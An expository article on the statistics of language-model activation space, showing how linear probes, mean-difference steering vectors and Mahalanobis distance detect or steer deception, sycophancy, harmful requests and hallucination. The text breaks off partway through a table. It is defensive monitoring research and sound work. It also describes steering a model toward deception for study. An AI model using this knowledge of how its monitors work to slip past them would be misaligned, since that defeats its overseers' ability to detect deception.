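# Geometric assumptions about activation space behind probing, steering and anomaly detection

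## Activations and the three families of methods

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of intermediate steps, and at each step it computes a vector, an ordered list of numbers. These vectors are its activations, and the space they lie in, with one axis for each number in the list, is its activation space. Several safety methods for language models use activations. Developers examine them for signs of deception or of a harmful request, edit them to change a model's behaviour, and compare them with activations from inputs they already trust. The methods use simple geometric tools: a flat boundary, the difference between two averages, and a distance from a centre. Each tool works best when activations form a cloud of a particular shape, and whether they do is an empirical question.

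### From text to vectors

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. Most current language models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately.

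A transformer layer adds its results to the vector it received and does not replace it. If h is a token's vector on entering a layer, the vector on leaving is

h + (output of attention) + (output of MLP).

The vector at any layer equals the embedding plus everything that the attention modules and MLPs have added up to that point (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). For example, if the embedding is (1, 0), the first layer's attention adds (2, 1) and its MLP adds (0, 2), then the next layer receives (3, 3). This sum leaves out normalisation, which rescales the input to each module. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel between layers. It also points out that one could rotate the whole space, rotate every matrix that interacts with it to match, and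 leave the model's behaviour unchanged. In theory, then, no single coordinate is special, which is one reason to look for meaning in directions that combine many coordinates.

Each vector contains hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) used Llama 2 7B Chat, an open-weight model from Meta with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector. Recording the stream once per layer for a 100-token prompt yields 3,200 vectors, or about 13 million numbers.

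Most methods need one vector per input, so researchers have to choose a layer and reduce its many token vectors to one. A common choice is to use the last token's vector, which can reflect the whole text because each token's vector in these models can draw on the tokens before it. Another is to average over tokens. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) uses both, along with a learned weighted average, but first restricts which tokens are included. For instance, when the system prompt tells the model to be deceptive, the prompt is excluded because a classifier could otherwise just detect the word "deceptive".

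Averaging over a long input can hide a high score on a single token. If one token in a thousand scores 10 for harmfulness and the rest score 0, the average is 0.01. A monitor can avoid this by scoring each token as it arrives, which also allows it to raise an alarm halfway through a request.

### Describing a cloud of activations

Two coordinates are enough to show all the quantities that these methods use. Suppose a tiny model produced these activations for four honest answers and four deceptive ones:

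- honest: (1, 1), (5, 5), (4, 2), (2, 4)
- deceptive: (5, 4), (9, 8), (8, 5), (6, 7)

The mean is the average taken coordinate by coordinate: (3, 3) for the honest answers and (7, 6) for the deceptive ones.

The covariance matrix, written Σ, describes how the points spread around their mean. For the honest answers, the first coordinate deviates from its mean of 3 by −2, 2, 1 and −1. The average of the squared deviations is the variance, 2.5, and the second coordinate has the same variance. The covariance of the two coordinates is the average product of their deviations, 1.5. Σ therefore has rows (2.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 2.5). Because the covariance is positive, the coordinates tend to rise together and the cloud is stretched along the diagonal, with variance 4 along that line and 1 across it.

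A direction is a vector of length 1. The step from the honest mean to the deceptive mean is (4, 3), which has length 5, so its direction is (0.8, 0.6). The projection of an activation onto a direction measures how far the activation extends along that direction. It equals the dot product of the two vectors, which is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. For the activation (5, 5), the projection is 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 5 = 7.

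Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two vectors match, regardless of their lengths. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and it ranges from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (same direction). For (4, 3) and (3, −1), the dot product is 9 and the lengths are 5 and about 3.16, so the cosine similarity is about 0.57, which corresponds to an angle of roughly 55 degrees.

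One measure of a detector's performance is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Projected onto (0.8, 0.6), the honest answers score 1.4, 7.0, 4.4 and 4.0, and the deceptive ones 6.4, 12.0, 9.4 and 9.0. Of the sixteen possible pairs of a deceptive and an honest answer, the deceptive answer scores higher in all but one (6.4 against 7.0), so the AUROC is 15/16, or about 0.94. Random guessing would give 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it is convenient for comparing detectors with different scales. However, it does not provide a cut-off, which anyone who deploys a detector has to choose.

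### Linear probes

A linear probe is a classifier that gives an activation x the score

w · x + b,

where w is a list of weights, one per coordinate, and b is a constant. The points with a score of exactly zero form a flat boundary at right angles to w: a line in two dimensions, a hyperplane in 4,096. With w = (3, −1) and b = −10.5, all four honest answers in the example score below zero and all four deceptive ones above it.

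Developers usually find w and b by logistic regression. They run labelled examples through the model and adjust w and b to reduce a penalty, without changing the model. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which uses probes to detect deception and sabotage, writes the penalty for one example as log(1 + e^(−ys)), where s is the score and y is +1 for a falsehood and −1 otherwise. The penalty is almost zero when the score is far on the correct side of zero, and grows as the score moves toward the wrong side. The S-shaped logistic function then converts scores to probabilities, so a score of 0 becomes 50% and a score of 0.5 becomes about 62%.

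Probes need little extra compute because the model has already produced the activations they read. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe research at Google DeepMind on probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks. This research informed the company's deployment of such probes in user-facing versions of Gemini. The paper also describes a cascade with two thresholds. The system accepts the probe's classification when the score is very low or very high, and sends the cases in between to a second language model, which takes far more compute to run.

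*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) uses the per-token approach. It updates a harm score as a request unfolds and flags the text at the first token that takes the score over the threshold. The probe normalises its inputs, applies a nonlinear processing step and keeps a running memory of earlier tokens. Without these features, it reduces to the linear probe w · x + b.

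A successful probe shows that researchers can extract a piece of information from the activations. To find out whether the model uses that information, they have to change the activations and observe the output.

### Mean differences and steering

The mean-difference vector is

δ = μ₁ − μ₀,

the mean activation of one class minus that of the other. In the example it is (7, 6) − (3, 3) = (4, 3). Computing it takes two averages and a subtraction, with no training.

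δ has two uses. As a classifier, it provides the weights of a linear probe, which projects each activation onto δ and applies a threshold. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) includes a deception probe of this kind, called a "mass-mean probe", among its simple baselines. A natural threshold is halfway between the two projected means. In the example, this threshold misclassifies two answers, the honest (5, 5) and the deceptive (5, 4), while the probe with weights (3, −1) gets all eight right. Both probes are linear classifiers that differ only in how w and b are chosen.

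The second use is steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by editing its activations while it runs. The edit replaces x with

x + αδ,

where α sets the strength and a negative α pushes the opposite way. The later layers then continue from the altered vector. With α = 1, the honest mean (3, 3) lands exactly on the deceptive mean (7, 6). Every other activation moves by the same amount, wherever it started, so (1, 1) goes to (5, 4). Bajwa and Poesio use this scale, on which one unit of α is one gap between the classes, to steer deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and a model's awareness that a situation is high-stakes. The same edit can serve to suppress a behaviour, to provoke it for study, or to test whether a direction affects what the model does.

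Steering vectors usually come from matched pairs of texts. In one of Braun's examples, the prompt offers ten dollars now or a hundred dollars in a week. One copy ends with the letter for the impatient answer and the other with the letter for the patient one. Braun records the activation at that letter in each copy, subtracts, and averages the differences over many such prompts to get a vector for preferring immediate rewards. Whatever the two copies share should largely cancel. The average of the paired differences equals the difference of the two class means, so pairing affects the choice of texts but not the formula.

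### Distance from trusted data

Probes and mean differences both need examples of the behaviour in question. A developer who cannot say in advance what will go wrong may have only examples of normal operation, and can then ask how far a new activation lies from those. The squared Mahalanobis distance is

(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of the trusted data, Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of that matrix, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row so that the multiplication works. With a single coordinate, the formula reduces to the familiar count of standard deviations from the mean, squared. With many, it measures each deviation in units of the data's own spread in that direction.

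If the honest answers are the trusted data, the points (5, 5) and (5, 1) are equally far from the mean (3, 3) by ordinary distance. But the squared Mahalanobis distance is 2 for (5, 5), which lies along the diagonal, where the cloud is wide, and 8 for (5, 1), which lies across the diagonal, where the cloud is narrow.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, applied the distance to image classifiers. They computed a mean for each image class and one covariance matrix shared by all classes, then scored each new image by its distance to the nearest class. Work on language models often uses a single trusted set. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, hypothesize that a model's activations are statistical outliers when it behaves abnormally,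 and propose discarding flagged cases or investigating them further. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) fits its detector only to easy questions, because trusted answers to hard ones may not exist.

For 4,096 coordinates, the covariance matrix has more than eight million distinct entries, and it has no inverse unless the trusted set contains more examples than coordinates. One alternative is to keep only the variances and ignore how coordinates vary together. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) does this when it compares the change from one layer to the next with clean data. This discards information, so in the example (5, 5) and (5, 1) would have the same squared distance, 3.2.

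Here are the scores that all three formulas assign to the eight answers:

| Activation | Class | Linear probe, w = (3, −1) | Projection onto the direction of δ | Squared Mahalanobis distance from honest data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | honest | −8.5 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| (5, 5) | honest | −0.5 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| (4, 2) | honest | −0.5 | 4.4 | 2.0 |
| (2, 4) | honest | −8.5 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| (5, 4) | deceptive | 0.5 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
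| (9, 8) | deceptive | 8.5 | 12.0 | 15.6 |
| (8, 5) | deceptive | 8.5 | 9.4 | 10.6 |
| (6, 7) | deceptive | 0.5 | 9.0 | 6.6 |
| AUROC | | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.75 |

By Mahalanobis distance, the deceptive answer at (5, 4) is closer to the honest mean than any honest answer, so any threshold that flags it would also flag every honest answer. The distance measures how unusual an activation is, but harmful behaviour need not be unusual in the directions that the distance weights most.

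### Linearity, isotropy and Gaussianity

Textbook accounts of these methods rest on three assumptions about the cloud of activations. Linearity means the model encodes a concept as a direction, so an activation's projection onto that direction tracks how strongly the concept is present. The linear representation hypothesis extends this to concepts in general. Isotropy means activations centre on the origin and have the same variance in every direction. Gaussianity means activations, or those within each class, follow a multivariate normal distribution, which a mean and a covariance matrix describe completely.

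Carnegie Mellon teaches statistics students that every classification method derives from assumptions and does very well when they are true or nearly true. A method can also do well when its assumptions are false. Penn State's *9.2.7*, a page of an online statistics course, takes a linear classifier derived for Gaussian classes with a common covariance matrix and applies it to classes that have neither property. The classifier can still produce a good boundary, though it does poorly on some other data.

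The eight answers above illustrate the same point on a small scale. The four honest answers are centered away from the origin, have four times as much variance along one diagonal as along the other, and do not look Gaussian. The linear probe still separates the classes perfectly, because it needs only a line between the honest and deceptive answers. Mahalanobis distance requires only a mean and an invertible covariance matrix. Gaussianity is needed to convert the distance into a probability, for example to set a threshold that exactly 1% of normal inputs will exceed.

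## What each method assumes about the data

A single statistical model yields the linear probe, the mean difference and the Mahalanobis distance. In this model, each class of activations follows a Gaussian distribution, with mean μ₀ for honest answers and μ₁ for deceptive ones. The density of a Gaussian at a point x is a constant times e^(−D²/2), where D is the Mahalanobis distance from x to the mean. The density is highest at the mean, and it is the same at all points with equal D, which form an ellipsoid around the mean.

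### Deriving the methods from Gaussian classes

To judge which class an activation came from, one can compare its density under the two distributions. The logarithm of their ratio, the log-likelihood ratio, is

½D₀² − ½D₁² + c,

where D₀ and D₁ are the distances to the two means, each computed with the covariance matrix of its own class, and c is a constant that equals zero when the two matrices are the same. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic theorem of statistics, no other score catches more deceptive answers at any given rate of false alarms, so none has a higher AUROC.

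If both classes have the same covariance matrix Σ, each squared distance contains the term xᵀΣ⁻¹x, and the two copies cancel. What remains is

δᵀΣ⁻¹x − ½δᵀΣ⁻¹(μ₀ + μ₁).

This has the form w · x + b, with w = Σ⁻¹δ. Statisticians call w the Fisher direction and the classifier linear discriminant analysis (LDA). For such data, the best possible boundary is flat.

If Σ is also a multiple of the identity matrix, each class forms a round cloud. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ then changes only the length of δ, so the mean-difference probe is optimal too. This condition is weaker than full isotropy because it restricts only the spread within each class. The activations need not centre on the origin, since subtracting one mean from the other removes any offset the classes share. The mean-difference probe is also optimal for elliptical classes if δ lies along a principal axis of the ellipse, because Σ⁻¹ does not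 change the direction of such a vector.

If the covariances differ, the quadratic terms do not cancel and the best boundary is a curve. For example, suppose a single coordinate has mean 0 in both classes and a standard deviation of 1 for honest answers and 3 for deceptive ones. The best rule classifies an answer as deceptive when the coordinate is above about 1.57 or below −1.57. Ranking answers by absolute value gives an AUROC of about 0.80. A linear probe can only rank them by the coordinate itself, in ascending or descending order, so its AUROC is 0.50.

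An anomaly detector has only the density of the trusted data and no examples of the second class. The logarithm of that density is −½D² plus a constant, where D is the Mahalanobis distance, so the least probable activations are those with the largest D. By the likelihood ratio, this is the best score if anomalies are equally likely to fall anywhere. If they mostly fall close to the trusted data, like the deceptive answer at (5, 4), a detector with examples of them can do much better.

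Whitening connects Mahalanobis distance to the Fisher probe. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through Mahalanobis Distance*, Oursland (2024) writes the squared distance as a sum over the principal axes of the cloud, where each term is the squared projection of the deviation from the mean onto an axis, divided by the variance along that axis. Dividing each projection by its standard deviation therefore turns the ellipse into a circle and Mahalanobis distance into ordinary distance. A rotated circle is still a circle, so many transformations whiten the same data, but they all give the same distances. A mean-difference probe on activations whitened with the within-class covariance gives the same scores, up to a constant, as a Fisher probe on the original activations.

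### A two-dimensional example

Suppose Σ = diag(100, 1), which means that the first coordinate has variance 100, the second has variance 1, and they are uncorrelated. The classes differ by δ = (2, 2). The signal-to-noise ratio of a probe is the gap between the projected class means divided by the standard deviation of the projections within a class:

SNR = wᵀδ / √(wᵀΣw).

If the projections are Gaussian, AUROC = Φ(SNR/√2), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) derives this by drawing one activation from each class and subtracting their scores. The difference has mean wᵀδ and variance 2wᵀΣw, since each draw contributes wᵀΣw. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive.

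| Probe | w | Gap between means | Standard deviation | SNR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | (2, 2) | 8 | 20.10 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| Fisher | (0.02, 2) | 4.04 | 2.01 | 2.01 | 0.92 |
| First coordinate only | (1, 0) | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Second coordinate only | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2.00 | 0.92 |

Both coordinates have the same gap between the classes, but the noise in the first has ten times the standard deviation. The mean-difference probe weights them equally, so the noise in the first coordinate obscures the signal in the second. The Fisher probe divides each weight by the variance, which gives the first coordinate a hundredth of the weight of the second. Dropping the first coordinate would lower the AUROC by only about 0.001.

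The mean-difference probe can lose more signal when the cloud is more elongated. If the largest variance in any direction is κ times the smallest, the probe keeps at least 2√κ/(κ + 1) of the best attainable signal-to-noise ratio, by Kantorovich's inequality. For κ = 4 this is 80%, so if the Fisher probe had an AUROC of 0.92, the mean-difference probe would have at least 0.87. For κ = 100 it is about 20%. The example reaches that minimum because δ has equal components along the widest and narrowest directions. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) rates steering directions by a version of the signal-to-noise ratio. It justifies this with a related result, that the mean-difference vector stays strongly aligned with the Fisher direction as long as κ is bounded after a constant is added to every variance.

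### Which assumptions are necessary

Gaussian classes with a shared covariance are sufficient for the results above, but most of them need less.

The Fisher direction maximises the signal-to-noise ratio whatever the shape of the distributions, because the proof by Ying and colleagues uses only means and covariances. With u = Σ^(½)w and q = Σ^(−½)δ, the ratio becomes the dot product of u and q divided by the length of u. This is largest when u points along q, which makes w a multiple of Σ⁻¹δ. The result also holds when the classes have different covariance matrices, with Σ as their average, though a curved boundary might then do better than any linear probe.

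Converting that ratio into an AUROC requires only that the scores within each class follow a normal distribution. This is a much weaker condition than requiring thousands of coordinates to be jointly Gaussian. A score adds up many coordinates, and such sums tend towards a normal distribution even when the individual coordinates are not normal. Ying and colleagues found that the scores of most of their probes were roughly Gaussian.

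When classes are far from Gaussian, a higher signal-to-noise ratio does not guarantee that a probe orders more pairs correctly. The eight honest and deceptive answers used earlier are an example, with four points per class in a regular pattern. The two classes have identical covariance matrices, and the Fisher direction is proportional to (11, 3). Its signal-to-noise ratio is 2.57, compared with 2.52 for the mean difference and 2.25 for the probe with weights (3, −1). Yet the (3, −1) probe orders all sixteen pairs correctly, while the other two each get one wrong.

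Logistic regression instead assumes that the log-odds of the deceptive class are a linear function of x. This holds for Gaussian classes with a shared covariance, and also for non-Gaussian classes whose coordinates are independent yes-or-no values. Even when the assumption is false, training still adjusts the weights to reduce the penalty, and the probe can work well if some flat boundary separates most of the examples. Logistic and Fisher probes often agree in practice. Ying and colleagues measured the covariance-weighted cosine similarity of other probes to a logistic direction and to a Fisher direction, and the two sets of similarities had a correlation above 0.99 in every setting. They expect more disagreement on harder tasks, since their own were balanced and easy.

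A linear probe needs the class means to differ. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, prove that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if the means are equal, under logistic loss and other convex losses. Replacing every activation with its class mean never raises a linear classifier's expected loss, and if the means are equal, this replacement makes the classes indistinguishable. The proof doesn't assume that activations are Gaussian or have a particular covariance. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, removed the component along δ from activations and found that detection of hallucinated answers fell to an AUROC of 0.499. They take this as evidence about the hallucination signal, but the theorem predicts roughly the same collapse for linear probes on any concept.

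Ranking points by Mahalanobis distance D also ranks them by improbability if the density depends only on D and falls as D grows. Several heavy-tailed distributions have this property. Thresholds depend more on the exact distribution. With two coordinates, 1% of Gaussian data have a squared distance above 9.2. If the distribution is unknown, the threshold has to come from Chebyshev's inequality, which guarantees a false alarm rate of at most 1% only when the threshold on squared distance is at least 200.

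### Estimating the covariance matrix

The example assumed that Σ was known, but in practice a developer has to estimate it. The main practical argument for the mean difference is that it does not need Σ. With 4,096 coordinates and 1,000 examples in two classes, the deviations from the class means span at most 998 dimensions, so the estimated variance is zero in more than 3,000 others. Along these directions a probe can separate the training examples perfectly, even with random labels.

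Some very high separations in published work probably arise this way. Ying and colleagues report the best attainable signal-to-noise ratio on the same activations they used to estimate the covariance. It exceeds 20 on every task, whereas an AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to a ratio of only about 2.3. For their data set on role-played deception, they used half of the 371 examples for estimation, while each activation in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model has 8,192 coordinates.

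Covariance shrinkage is the usual repair. It adds a constant λ to every variance before inverting the matrix:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ,

where I is the identity matrix. No variance is then below λ, so directions in which the sample happens to vary little cannot dominate the probe. A small λ gives nearly the Fisher direction if Σ has an inverse, and a very large λ gives the mean difference. With a known Σ, shrinkage only does harm: in the two-dimensional example, setting λ to the average variance, 50.5, lowers the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.70. Its benefit comes from reducing the error in an estimated matrix.

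That benefit is large with real activations. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) varied λ across six orders of magnitude in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They used true and false answers to questions for one concept, and positive and negative reviews for the other. In all six combinations of model and concept, probes performed best when λ was close to the average within-class variance, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98 on held-out texts, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the plain mean difference.

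Lee, Seo and Lim found a similar order when they averaged over three models and three data sets of hallucinated answers:

| Probe | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.834 |
| LDA with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which sets λ from the data | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression without a penalty on the weights | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression with a penalty on the squared length of w | 0.952 |
| The same penalised regression after whitening | 0.790 |

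Their tests rejected normality for both classes in all nine cases, so a method derived for Gaussian classes recovered most of the difference between the first and the best probe on data that were not Gaussian. The last row shows that whitening can also make a probe worse. With unlimited data, whitening would make no difference to logistic regression, which could undo the rescaling by changing its weights. With a limited sample, the penalty normally discourages the probe from relying on low-variance directions, which require large weights. Whitening magnifies thousands of these directions, which contain mostly noise, so the penalty no longer discourages the probe from using them.

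When positive examples are scarce, the mean of the positive class is uncertain as well. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes on one to ten examples of spam or dishonesty. Using all the available negative examples (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty) instead of a balanced set raised the average AUROC of the five best probes by about 0.05. They did not test LDA, but if the classes share a covariance matrix, one could estimate Σ almost entirely from the many negatives and use the few positives only to estimate the mean of their class.

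### Classifying well and changing behaviour

The Gaussian model gives different directions for telling two classes apart and for turning one into the other. If the classes share a covariance matrix, the deceptive distribution is the honest distribution shifted by δ, so adding δ to every honest activation reproduces it exactly. No multiple of the Fisher direction does this in the example, because (0.02, 2) moves activations almost entirely along the second coordinate. Adding δ also works for non-Gaussian classes, provided they differ only by a shift.

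Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain the difference with recordings of brain activity. If one channel records a signal plus the patient's heartbeat and another records only the heartbeat, the best classifier subtracts the second from the first, with weights (1, −1). Half of its weight falls on a channel that contains none of the signal. They call weights that extract the signal a filter, and distinguish them from the pattern, which describes where the signal appears in the data. For two classes, the Fisher direction is the filter and the mean difference is the pattern. Steering along the filter would change the heartbeat channel as much as the channel with the signal.

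Neither vector is guaranteed to change the model's behavior, because the derivation describes the distribution of activations at one layer and does not account for later layers.

Nora Belrose's argument for mean differences, published by EleutherAI, does make an assumption about what happens downstream. The model may use a concept that only correlates with the labels, such as what most people believe when the labels mark what is true. Belrose assumes that a linear readout β · x + α predicts the model's own concept and also predicts the labels better than a constant guess would, but assumes nothing else about β. Then β · δ, where δ is the mean difference, must be positive. Otherwise the readout would on average score the positive class no higher than the negative class, and a constant would predict the labels at least as well. Adding δ therefore always moves the readout the intended way. For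 any other direction, some readout that meets these assumptions moves the wrong way, so δ is the best choice in the worst case.

In the two-dimensional example, a readout with β = (3, −2) meets the premises because β · δ = 2. Adding a unit vector along δ raises the readout by 0.71, but adding one along the Fisher direction lowers it by 1.97.

However, the argument shows only that the effect has the right sign. The effect may be small, because β may be arbitrarily short. The sign errors that the argument rules out also matter little in this example, because the Fisher direction has the wrong sign only for readouts that separate the two classes with an AUROC below 0.56. The readout with β = (3, −2) has an AUROC of just 0.52. If the model's concept resembled the labels at all closely, both edits would push the right way. The assumption of linearity is a more serious limitation. The later layers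 of a language model are not linear, and a linear readout approximates them only for small edits, whereas steering often requires large ones.

The best edit also depends on how its size is measured. Suppose that the model's readout is the Fisher probe. For a fixed Euclidean length, the best edit lies along the Fisher direction, Σ⁻¹δ. For a fixed Mahalanobis length, which penalises movement in directions where activations vary little, the best edit lies along Σ(Σ⁻¹δ) = δ. A follow-up post from EleutherAI reports that, if the labels are known and the classes are balanced, the smallest edit that makes the class means equal moves each class by half of δ towards the other. This holds for every measure of size based on an inner product.

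Experiments mostly support using different vectors for probing and steering. Sadeghi and Becker tested both along the same family of directions. They compared steering edits with equal side effects, measured by how much each edit changed the model's predictions on unrelated text. In all six combinations, the best steering direction was closer to δ than the best probing direction was. On truthfulness, the best probing directions had only 21% to 64% of the effect of δ. On sentiment, they steered about as well as δ, and directions in between were stronger, but most of that advantage disappeared when the probe and the steering edit used the same texts. One such test reversed the truthfulness result. In Gemma, removing an instruction from the truthfulness prompt cut the effect of δ by two thirds, and the probing direction then steered 1.3 times as strongly as δ.

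The mean difference also includes everything else that differs between the two sets of texts. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) built training data in which about 90% of the examples came from one group of topics. A steering vector made from the class mean, minus the average of all class means, had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the topic direction. Its score for steering quality fell from 0.565 to 0.306, but was 0.543 when they first projected the vector onto directions in which the target class varied more than the other classes. Covariance can therefore improve steering without the inverse matrix that defines the Fisher direction. This result is compatible with Belrose's guarantee, which covers the sign of the effect on the intended concept but doesn't limit side effects.

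The table lists the conditions for each method, with the steering row leaving aside how later layers respond.

| Method | Assumption that makes it optimal | Weaker condition under which it still works |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher probe | Gaussian classes with a shared covariance | Different class means and a well-estimated or shrunken covariance; it then has the highest signal-to-noise ratio of any linear probe |
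| Mean-difference probe | The same, with equal variance in all directions | δ lies near a principal axis, or the variances differ only moderately |
| Logistic regression | Log-odds linear in the activation | A flat boundary separates most examples, with enough data or a penalty on the weights |
| Quadratic classifier | Gaussian classes with different covariances | The classes differ in mean or spread, with enough data to estimate both matrices |
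| Mahalanobis distance | Gaussian trusted data and anomalies equally likely everywhere | An invertible covariance estimate and anomalies far out relative to the spread of trusted data |
| Steering by adding δ | Classes that differ only by a shift | A roughly linear readout that correlates with the labels, which guarantees only the sign of the effect |

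## Isotropy: mean offset and dominant directions

A mean-difference probe is optimal when each class has equal variance in every direction, regardless of how far the classes lie from the origin. Language model researchers often use "isotropy" for both equal variance and closeness to the origin, and the most popular measure responds mainly to distance from the origin. Reports of extreme anisotropy are therefore a poor guide to whether a probe will work.

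Let m be the mean and Σ the covariance matrix of all activations at a layer, pooled across classes. The activations are isotropic if m = 0 and Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix. They can depart from this in two independent ways. A mean offset is a nonzero m, which every activation shares. Dominant directions are directions with far more variance than the rest. *IsoScore* (Rudman, Gillman and colleagues, 2021) defines isotropy by Σ alone, so activations with equal variance in every direction count as isotropic however far their mean is from the origin.

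### Why unrelated activations point the same way

Take two independent activations, x = m + u and y = m + v, where u and v are deviations with mean zero and covariance Σ. Their dot product is

‖m‖² + m · u + m · v + u · v,

and the last three terms average zero. The squared length of each activation averages ‖m‖² + tr Σ, where tr Σ, the trace, is the sum of the variances of all coordinates. If the lengths do not vary much, dividing one by the other gives

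expected cosine ≈ ‖m‖² / (‖m‖² + tr Σ).

This formula depends only on the total variance, so the shape of the cloud doesn't matter. With 4,096 coordinates of variance 1, a typical deviation from the mean has length 64. An offset of length 637, about ten times as long, gives an expected cosine of 0.99 even though the cloud is round.

Centring the activations, by subtracting their mean m from each one, reduces the expected cosine between pairs to about zero, even if all the points lie on one line, which is the least isotropic cloud possible. If the points on that line are spread evenly on both sides of their mean, half of the pairs have a cosine of 1 after centring and the other half have a cosine of −1.

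A large offset squeezes cosines into a narrow range but does not erase the information in them. Suppose the expected cosine is 0.99 and the deviations all have the same length and are perpendicular to m. Two activations then have a cosine of 1 if their deviations are identical, 0.99 if their deviations are perpendicular to each other, and 0.98 if they are opposite.

Averaging over tokens worsens the compression because it shrinks the deviations but not the offset. If single tokens have an expected cosine of 0.5, averages over 100 independent tokens have an expected cosine of 0.99. Tokens from the same text are not independent, so the real increase is smaller.

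Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, found both a mean offset and dominant directions in older word vectors such as word2vec and GloVe, which give each word one fixed vector. The mean was between a sixth and a half as long as the average word vector, which implies an expected cosine below about 0.3. After centring, roughly 10 of the 300 directions still had much more variance than the others. Mu and Viswanath subtracted the mean and then removed the top two or three principal components, the directions of greatest variance, which encoded word frequency to a significant degree. This improved estimates of sentence similarity by 4% on average over 21 data sets. It improved performance on word analogies by only 0.4%, probably because analogies rely on differences between vectors, and subtraction already cancels part of what the vectors share.

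*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured the average cosine similarity between transformer activations for randomly chosen words. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. Ethayarajh concluded that the activations occupy a narrow cone. This correctly describes their angles from the origin, but a round cloud with a large offset from the origin would give the same numbers. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) credits Biś, Podkorytov and Liu (2021) with the point that much of the apparent anisotropy came from a common shift, and that the embeddings were closer to isotropic without it.

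### Three measures that disagree

The mean random cosine measures the offset relative to the total variance. Two other common measures ignore the offset and describe Σ.

One measure is the number of principal components needed to account for a given share of the variance, such as 98%. It requires centred data. Without centring, a layer with a mean cosine of 0.99 would appear to need only one component, because the direction of the mean vector m alone would account for at least 99% of the average squared length.

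The other is IsoScore. If v₁, …, vₙ are the variances along the n principal components, the seven-step procedure that Rudman and colleagues give simplifies to

IsoScore = (k − 1) / (n − 1), where k = (v₁ + … + vₙ)² / (v₁² + … + vₙ²).

The number k is an effective count of directions. If ten directions have equal variance and the others have none, k is 10. An IsoScore of 1 means equal variance in every direction, and 0 means all points lie on a line. After centring, 1/k is roughly the average squared cosine of two random activations, so this average retains information about Σ that the average cosine loses.

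Three artificial clouds with 4,096 coordinates show how far the measures can diverge:

| Cloud | Mean random cosine | IsoScore | Components for 98% of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance 1 in every direction, offset of length 637 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 4,015 |
| Variance 1 in two directions and 0 in the rest, no offset | 0 | 0.0002 | 2 |
| Variance 1,000 in one direction and 1 in the rest, no offset | 0 | 0.006 | 3,995 |

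In the last cloud, one direction has a fifth of the total variance. IsoScore squares the variances, so that direction almost entirely determines the score. The component count still has to cover most of the other four fifths, which are spread over thousands of directions.

Rudman and colleagues tested five measures of isotropy against six properties derived from their definition of it. The mean random cosine failed five of the six tests, and IsoScore passed them all. But they designed IsoScore around the same definition. It is also a single number, so one can't tell from it which directions dominate or whether those directions carry anything of interest.

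### Two models with the same cosine

Holmström and colleagues provide the clearest case of the measures diverging in real models. They compared four existing measures of how similarly language models represent different languages, using 21 base models from five families, with 125 million to 14 billion parameters. The input was 1,012 sentences, each in ten languages. As an outside check, they fine-tuned every model on English examples of five tasks and tested it in up to nine other languages, which gave each model a transfer score. They also recorded the mean cosine of 5,000 random pairs of activations and the number of components needed to explain 98% of the variance.

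The table gives results for five of the models. GMM dominance and ILO are two of the four measures of sharing, and the component counts come from the layer with the most sharing.

| Model | Coordinates | Mean cosine | Components for 98% | GMM dominance | ILO | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 0.99 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
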